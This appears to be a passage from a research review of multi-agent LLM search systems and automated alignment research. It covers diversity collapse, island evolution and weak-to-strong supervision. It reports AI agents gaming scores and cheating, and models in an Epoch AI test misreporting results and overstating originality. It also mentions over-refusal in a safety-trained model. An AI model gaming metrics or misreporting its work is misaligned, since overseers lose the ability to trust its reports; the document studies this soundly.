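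In the logs for the processor task, 36% of attempts built on another agent's code. Those attempts set a new record 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, which implies about 4.5% for the rest. This difference may overstate the benefit of borrowing, because agents have most reason to borrow code when it is in the lead, and an attempt that starts from the leading program is more likely to set a record whoever wrote that program. A fair comparison would include only attempts that started from the leading program.

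Agents can also build on one another's work without a common goal. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which language model agents gather food, communicate, reproduce and die. They can write text artefacts that outlast them and that other agents can read and modify. In this world, unlike in most earlier simulations, artefacts persist, resources are scarce and lives are short. Under these conditions, agents derived new artefacts from earlier ones, producing branching families.

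Runs turned out differently, however, and the researchers attribute the differences to particular innovations and forms of organisation. They say that the persistence of artefacts supported more complex behaviour and culture. The artefacts formed branching families, which shows that agents inherited and changed one another's work. But accumulation in the sense used here also requires later artefacts to be better than earlier ones, and inheritance alone does not establish this because the world has no set objective.

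### How discussion narrows the ideas

Agents that talk to one another can lose variety in their ideas even when their prompts give them different roles. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a research topic, after which the group or an editor agent wrote one proposal. Each kind of group held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, mostly using DeepSeek-V3. The researchers used the Vendi score to estimate how many distinct ideas the proposals contained.

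Groups of agents playing early-career researchers scored 8.08, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. Groups led by a senior expert converged about as strongly as groups without roles. In discussions among equals, agents in senior roles produced more varied proposals than those in junior roles, so expertise alone did not cause the narrowing. It seems to come from combining expertise with hierarchy.

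Larger groups added almost no diversity. Chen and colleagues report that the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven. Multiplying by the number of agents shows that the score itself rose slightly, from about 3.1 to 3.3. Every discussion ends in one proposal however many agents take part, so the score per agent would have fallen to 0.44 even if group size had no effect. Because the larger groups had more agents talking, they would look worse at equal compute.

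Agents started with the most variety when they wrote down ideas separately before the discussion. When the researchers split the agents into small subgroups and reshuffled these every round, variety recovered midway and the agents kept criticising one another for longer.

Ideas became more spread out within each discussion as the agents refined them, but separate groups ended up with similar proposals. Someone who observed only one discussion could therefore miss the narrowing.

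Chen and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes mainly from how agents interact rather than from a weakness of the model. Their results suggest that both matter, since groups of GPT-5.1 agents stayed within a narrow range under every structure they tried. It is also unclear whether the narrowing did any harm, because nobody carried out the proposals. A language model rated their quality, giving the expert groups 8.50 out of 10 and the more varied junior groups 7.88.

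CORAL's agents overlapped too, even though they worked separately. Qu and colleagues extracted keywords from the titles of the agents' attempts and divided the number of keywords two agents shared by the number that either had used. On the processor task, the average was 0.43. They conclude that more than half of each agent's strategies were unique, but this does not follow. If two lists are equally long and share a fraction $s$ of their entries, the measure is

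$$J = \frac{s}{2 - s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{2J}{1+J} = \frac{0.86}{1.43} \approx 0.60.$$

Two agents therefore shared about 60% of their keywords. On a task of packing irregular shapes, where the measure was 0.31, they shared about 47%. Some overlap is unavoidable when agents read the same notes, but the agents also started out identical, which Qu and colleagues list as a limitation.

### When exchange combines solutions and when it only spreads one

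Interaction between agents narrowed the ideas in Chen and colleagues' discussions but seems to have helped GEA and CORAL. One likely reason is that agents in GEA and CORAL exchange programs that an evaluator has already scored, and each agent keeps its own version. In a discussion, agents exchange untested ideas and have to end with a single proposal, which they can choose simply by agreeing on it.

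Exchange also needs something to combine. Take the earlier example of a model that picks path A over path B 90% of the time, and suppose the best design requires a part from each path. Four copies of the model will have both parts between them only 34% of the time. If a model with the opposite preference replaces two of the copies, the probability becomes

$$1 - 2 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.98.$$

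It would take about 39 copies of the first model alone to reach 98%. Adding the second model would not help if it also preferred A, so whether the models' preferences differ matters more than how many different models there are.

GEA includes an example of each kind of exchange. Its best agent combined tools from different parents, which was possible because one agent can hold many tools. In another experiment, Weng and colleagues deliberately broke an agent's code and paired that agent with a working one. GEA repaired the fault in 1.4 iterations on average, compared with 5.0 for an agent on its own. Sharing was useful here, but it only spread a solution that the working agent already had.

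Spreading becomes a problem when it replaces an alternative that still needs time. CORAL prompts stalled agents to try a fundamentally different approach, but also to restart from the best-scoring program. An agent that follows both instructions abandons its own lineage and continues from the leader's. The prompt then calls for at least two or three evaluations before the agent judges the new approach. In Ran and colleagues' kernel searches, some of the best routes needed dozens of attempts to overtake the leader.

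Li and Ramakrishnan (2026) take more care to keep their groups apart in *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs*. They search for formulas that turn the columns of a data table into better inputs for a prediction model. Each of five groups, called islands, explores one family of formulas, such as ratios and products, averages over groups of rows, or changes over time. People chose these families, much as they might assign research directions to agents, so the islands do not depend on the LLM to find different starting points.

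An island receives outside material only when it has stalled, which the system defines as an average improvement of at most 0.01 over five generations. The exchange then has three steps:

1. The stalled island $i$ picks the donor island $j$ with the highest weight $w_{j \to i}$, which reflects how much earlier transfers from that island helped.
2. The language model sees the best formulas from both islands and writes a hybrid that still fits the stalled island's family.
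3. The system updates the weight to $0.7\,w_{j \to i} + 0.3\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the improvement that the transfer brought.

A hybrid might divide a seven-day average of sales by the sales three days earlier, taking the average and the earlier value from the time-based island and the division from the arithmetic island.

At equal evaluation budgets, this system had the best average result on 24 of 29 datasets. It beat LLM-FE, the most similar evolutionary method, on all 29. When Li and Ramakrishnan removed or changed one part at a time, merging all the islands into one population reduced performance the most. Exchanging at fixed intervals and choosing donors at random each performed worse than the full method, and copying a donor's formulas unchanged brought only limited gains.

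These results support waiting until a group has stalled before putting it in contact with others, at least when its material combines easily. Formulas do, because almost any two can form a third. Two ways of organising a kernel may be incompatible, in which case a hybrid could be worse than either. Requiring hybrids to fit the receiving island's family also matters, because it keeps the islands from all moving to the same path after contact, as some of Derex and Boyd's human groups did.

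### Effective population size and the missing experiment

The available evidence suggests that effective population size grows much more slowly than the number of agents when they all run the same model, though none of these studies measured it. Four copies covered no more of the Core War grid than one node with the same number of calls, and going from three to seven agents barely widened the range of research proposals. Both results concern the variety of ideas, not how well the agents carry them out. Using different models can increase effective population size, but by an unknown amount.

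One could measure a connected group's effective size by running many agents separately and calculating the expected best score of $n$ of them for each $n$. The effective size is the $n$ at which this curve reaches the group's average result. If four connected agents do only as well as the best of two separate ones, their effective size is two. If they do as well as the best of ten, exchange has produced results that separate attempts rarely reach, which is evidence of accumulation. CORAL's comparison provides one point on such a curve, at $n = 4$, for each of three tasks.

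The existing experiments also do not separate the effect of group size from the effect of connections between members. DEI compares one node with four but does not test four nodes that never exchange champions. GEA uses only pairs, and CORAL compares groups of one and four. Chen and colleagues vary both size and communication but have no objective score for the proposals. *TerraLingua* cites an earlier study in which groups of language models, like groups of people, innovated most when they were only partly connected. That finding supports limiting contact but does not establish the effect of group size.

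The missing experiment would cross the two factors. It would test groups of, say, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents with no contact, contact only after a stall, or constant contact, and repeat each combination with copies of one model and with a mixture. The total number of tokens would have to stay the same. This creates a trade-off, because each of 16 agents gets only a sixteenth of the budget and may run out of tokens before its idea becomes competitive. The tasks should include one whose best design combines separately developed parts and one that a single lineage can solve.

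The researchers would also need to record which principle each agent follows before its first contact with the others. If copies of a model already agree at that point, limiting contact will not make them independent, so the researchers will have to use different models or assign the agents different directions. If the copies start with different principles and converge only after contact, fewer or later exchanges should help.

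## Automated alignment researchers

If copies of one model produce similar ideas, assigning them different directions may make their work more independent. Wen and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on an open problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Progress on most alignment problems is too hard to score for a design loop, but progress on this one can be measured numerically.

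### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of that problem. A weak model, the teacher, labels training examples with some mistakes, and researchers look for a way to train a stronger model, the student, on those labels so that it outperforms the teacher. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion.

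The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If $A$ is the student's accuracy with a new method, $A_{\text{weak}}$ the teacher's accuracy and $A_{\text{true}}$ the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{weak}}}.$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels 80% of the time. A method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

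Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The agents were free to invent new methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using agents. They could also submit as many attempts as they liked and see each score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents use the test data to choose between methods, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

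Each agent worked in an isolated environment, posted findings to a shared forum, and could download the others' code. One of the resulting methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates good replies from bad ones, and gives more weight to training examples where that pattern agrees with the teacher. It then adjusts the student until its output no longer depends on the order of the two replies being compared, and combines 16 students trained this way.

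A method with this many parts looks like the product of accumulation. Early in the runs, the agents' methods grew more complex as their scores rose; later, scores kept rising while complexity stayed level. But Wen and colleagues do not report comparing these runs with the same number of independent attempts, or with nine agents that could not read the forum.

### Teams with and without assigned directions

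The reported comparison is between two teams of nine agents. Each agent in the directed team started with a different one-line suggestion, while the undirected team got none. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, describes the suggestions as deliberately vague. Examples include using tools for examining a model's internal workings and changing the weight of training examples.

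To track how varied the ideas were, the researchers had Claude sort each one into one of eleven families, including self-training (in which the student learns from its own predictions), data filtering and combining several models. At every step they calculated the entropy of the active agents' distribution across these families. The undirected agents soon converged on a few families, particularly self-training, while the directed agents stayed spread out.

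The directed team also improved faster and finished higher, at 0.97. The undirected team reached "almost triple the human baseline", or a little under 0.69. Its nine agents still did far better than the two researchers, but the directed team's result shows that the same model could have done much better on the same task.

Each condition seems to have been a single team, so it is uncertain how much of this difference would reappear in a second experiment. The confidence bands around the entropy curves come from resampling the agents within a team, so they do not measure variation between teams. Those agents are also not independent, because they read one another's posts.

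The content of the suggestions may also have helped, apart from their variety. People who know the field wrote them, and a hint to examine the student's internal activity is useful even to an agent working alone. A third team, in which all nine agents received the same good suggestion, would help separate the value of the hints from the value of giving agents different ones.

### Repeating the comparison with more teams

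A follow-up study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), repeated a similar comparison seven times. Agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods for training a small model, and each method got about half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents shared a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard with everyone's code.

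The researchers measured each behaviour with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ numbers and takes the $n$th root. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.4, while one that closes 90%, 30% and 0% scores zero, even though both average 40%. An agent therefore cannot do well by improving on one benchmark alone.

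Anthropic reports in its short account of the study that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. On the seven behaviours for which experienced safety researchers had also submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours per idea but could not test and revise it. Because the agents' result was the highest of about 150 noisy scores, Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct contest.

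The jailbreak task was used to compare ways of giving teams a starting direction. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea that all five agents shared, and seven received five different ideas, one per agent. Teams with five ideas started with an entropy of 1.9 bits across eight families of methods (an effective number of 3.7 families), compared with 1.5 bits (2.8 families) for teams that shared one. This difference in diversity disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families. Their final scores were too close to tell apart, although the teams without any human idea finished slightly ahead.

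This result comes from more teams than the April one, but the two do not quite contradict each other. The April suggestions were single vague lines, whereas agents in the follow-up received complete proposals, had to implement these first, and could then switch to anything that worked better. The leaderboard also made it easy to see which family was winning and to copy its code. The agents thus had the means and the incentive to converge, as Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups did. Different starting points apparently need some protection afterwards to keep a team diverse.

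The jailbreak teams may have lost nothing by converging, if one family of methods was the best available. The agents also converged when working on other behaviours. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from the published literature.

A further experiment on sycophancy shows how much less the agents could have achieved if they had settled on a worse family of methods. When they could only train the model to imitate example answers, they closed at most 4.5% of the gap with data they made themselves, although they tried more methods in that run than in any other. When they could also use a training objective that keeps the model close to a better-behaved version of itself, they closed 18.7%. Without restrictions they closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from one run, but the differences are large, and trying more methods did not make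 up for being limited to a worse family. The unrestricted agents found the better family without help, probably because the literature they had read already favoured it.

Forcing the agents away from familiar methods had mixed results. In two additional runs, a proposal went ahead only if a language model judged that researchers would find it surprising. On power seeking, the winning method matched the usual one on the benchmarks and behaved much more safely in a separate audit. On sycophancy, the winning method did better than the usual one on the benchmarks but worse in the audit.

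Chen, Wen and Kirchner also report that the ten main runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, which they describe as the exploratory part of the search. The timing alone is weak evidence that exploration produced the gains, because chance alone could produce it. If 150 attempts were independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the best of the first 37 would on average be about 80% of the best of all 150.

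### Ready-made ideas, fixed workflows and shared findings

Wen and colleagues compared several other ways of organising the agents while building their system. They call the results preliminary because these came from many development runs, not a full-scale test.

Vague directions worked better than ready-made ideas. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, too many belonged to the same few families, and further rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas also sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted time. Similarly, in the earlier benchmark *MLRC-Bench* (2025), agents built on GPT-4o received ideas from another model, or from strong papers and competition entries, and neither source consistently improved their results. In the follow-up study, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well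 as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

A fixed workflow also made the agents perform worse. It required them to propose ideas, plan, write code, run a small test, and then run a full one. Agents with no prescribed steps often began with an experiment that needed little compute to check the assumption behind an idea, and trained a model only if the assumption held.

The best arrangement for sharing findings was to copy all of them into each agent's own workspace. Agents that had to query a remote database found only what matched their keywords, while agents with local copies could browse and come across something unexpected. In terms of the cultural models, storage was perfect in every version, but the versions differed in how much of the stored knowledge reached the next attempt.

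When the follow-up study removed the forum altogether on the sycophancy task, the share of the gap closed within 150 methods fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than this drop, so the effect of sharing is still unknown.

### Reading logs or selecting by score

Wen and colleagues also argue that agents that examine their own experiments are a better basis for automated research than evolutionary search. Their example is a promising idea that scores badly because training became numerically unstable. A search that uses only the score may abandon the whole direction. An agent can find the cause in the training logs, change a setting and run the experiment again. They add that agents will get better at this as models improve, while a fixed rule for selecting candidates will not.

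Ran and colleagues' kernel searches may have had this problem, since they often gave a slow new approach only a few more attempts. But evolutionary search can use more than the score. AlphaEvolve's prompts include feedback from the evaluator, and hyperagents can read all earlier results while still drawing parents from an archive.

Access to logs also does not guarantee that an agent will fix a failure. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits were no more likely to fix the failures that had prompted them than other failures. Stronger agents may make better use of logs. Wen and colleagues give no figures for a direct comparison, so their argument is a plausible interpretation of experience during development.

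A controlled comparison of search strategies gives it partial support. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, ran six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks, three times each. All six used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same budget of 100 experiments, so only their strategies differed. The table shows four of them, with improvement measured as a share of the full range of possible scores:

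| Agent | Strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Searches a tree of experiments and keeps a written journal | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if it raises the score | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Improves the best program or repairs a failed one | Middle of the six |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves a population of programs | Middle of the six |

As Wen and colleagues would expect, evolutionary search was not the best strategy. But the simplest rule, which selects by score alone, did as well as an elaborate system with a journal. The experiment compares whole strategies, so it does not isolate the value of reading logs.

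The best strategy depended on the task. Autoresearch did well where small changes often helped and stalled where most changes failed. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts by improving a single program and switches to several branches when progress stops. It beat all six, but they designed it after studying these results, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks.

They also found that agents who improved early and searched in a consistent direction did better, while the number of distinct solutions made no significant difference. An earlier paper about the benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), reported that agents with more diverse solutions did better when the underlying model was the same. Both findings are correlations across a small number of agents. Counting solutions can also mislead. OpenEvolve produced the most distinct solutions of the six agents, but all of its solutions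 stayed close to the starting program.

### How far the gains travelled

A method adds little to alignment research if it works only on the data an agent used to find it. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions and code were correct. They retuned the methods' settings but changed nothing else. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it scored about twice as high as the best human-tuned method. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code than for mathematics.

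In a production-scale trial, the researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that scored 0.97. The tested method estimates where the weak labels are probably wrong and corrects them using the strong model's own preferences. On the production data those preferences were too weak to help, and the researchers had tried only one simple way of measuring them. A single trial is little evidence of whether better methods would transfer.

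The gains in the follow-up study generalised better. For all ten behaviours, the leading method did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. One reason may be that the agents had to satisfy several benchmarks at once, a change Wen and colleagues had recommended after the April experiment.

Some of the methods that improved safety may also have made the models less useful. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but they used so few test questions that the check could miss a drop of 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them.

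In a test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning training set had only about 2,400 examples, but the loop selected it by its score on the same audit used to measure the result, and that audit covered only the ten behaviours under study. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the study, states that the finding does not directly apply to alignment as a whole.

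### Gains in the measure and gains in the goal

In the April experiment, the agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers had not foreseen any of them. As with overfitting to public test cases, a loop can accumulate these gains as it does real ones, because both raise the score.

False improvements, which raise the score only by exploiting some peculiarity of the test, are likely to make up a growing share of accepted changes during a run. Suppose that early on, 10% of proposals improve the method itself and 1% are false improvements. If the loop keeps everything that scores higher, about one in eleven accepted changes is false. Real improvements become rarer as the method matures. If they fall to 0.5% of proposals while false ones stay at 1%, two out of three accepted changes are false. The score keeps rising throughout, so the progress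 curve doesn't show this shift.

Chance also inflates the best score. If 150 equally good methods each receive a score with a random error of two points, the highest score will be about five points too high on average. Retesting the top method on new data removes this inflation. But a false gain built into the method survives repeated tests of the same kind, and only a different measure can expose it.

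Chen, Wen and Kirchner made several checks of this sort. In one, a team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team could see its score on only one benchmark, where it closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same behaviour, its winning method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. In a larger experiment with jailbreaks, three teams each improved on the one benchmark they could see, but on average their winning methods barely changed the scores on the others.

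Using several benchmarks reduces the problem but may not remove it. To check this, the researchers took methods from different places on two leaderboards and tested the trained models with Petri, an auditing tool. In a Petri audit, one language model invents situations meant to provoke the unwanted behaviour, and a judge rates the response from 1 to 10, where lower is safer:

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
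|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard made the models much safer than methods at the bottom did, but methods at the top did almost no better in the audit than those in the middle, despite their higher benchmark scores. Four methods per behaviour are too few to show whether the benefit stops or only becomes too small to detect. If it stops, a loop on these tasks could end much sooner and lose little except a higher benchmark score.

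Another experiment shows how much a missing criterion can distort a search. Twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to do better on ten safety measures at once, with the Petri audit as the score. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0 out of 100, but a separate check rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best model that passed scored 21.6, and every submission between those two scores failed the same check. Without that check, the loop would have chosen a model that scored more than twice as high on safety but refused more harmless requests.

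After that best accepted model, the agents made 41 more submissions over 15 hours without improving on it. The plateau depended on the limit on refusals, since the agents could still reach higher safety scores by exceeding that limit. Chen, Wen and Kirchner think there may be a way to make the model safer without extra refusals, but nobody has found one, so it is unclear whether the search stopped too early.

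The researchers also used a model to check all 1,601 methods from the main study for cheating. The check confirmed 39 cases (2.4%), none of which was a winning method. It depends on agents writing down what they are trying to do, so it would be less reliable if they tried to hide their intentions.

### Can agents invent a new training method?

Most of the successful methods in the follow-up study refined published techniques. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test in which models had to invent a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Early results, reported in October 2026, covered Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. For comparison, the researchers used SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither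 model had seen the SDPO paper.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but also slowed training. At equal training time, the part of the method that counted achieved 15%, and that part seems to have come from techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups mentioned this only in passing or not at all. They also overstated the originality of their methods. The researchers had to check the submissions by hand to discover that they contained little of substance.

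The result concerns two models and one target invention, and other problems may be easier, but it fits a broader pattern. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses two case studies to argue that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, and that much of AI research doesn't meet this condition.

Some models fell short even when the idea was available to them. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper but still did not match its results. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. In Ran and colleagues' experiments, naming the expert's approach to a kernel also failed to help some models.
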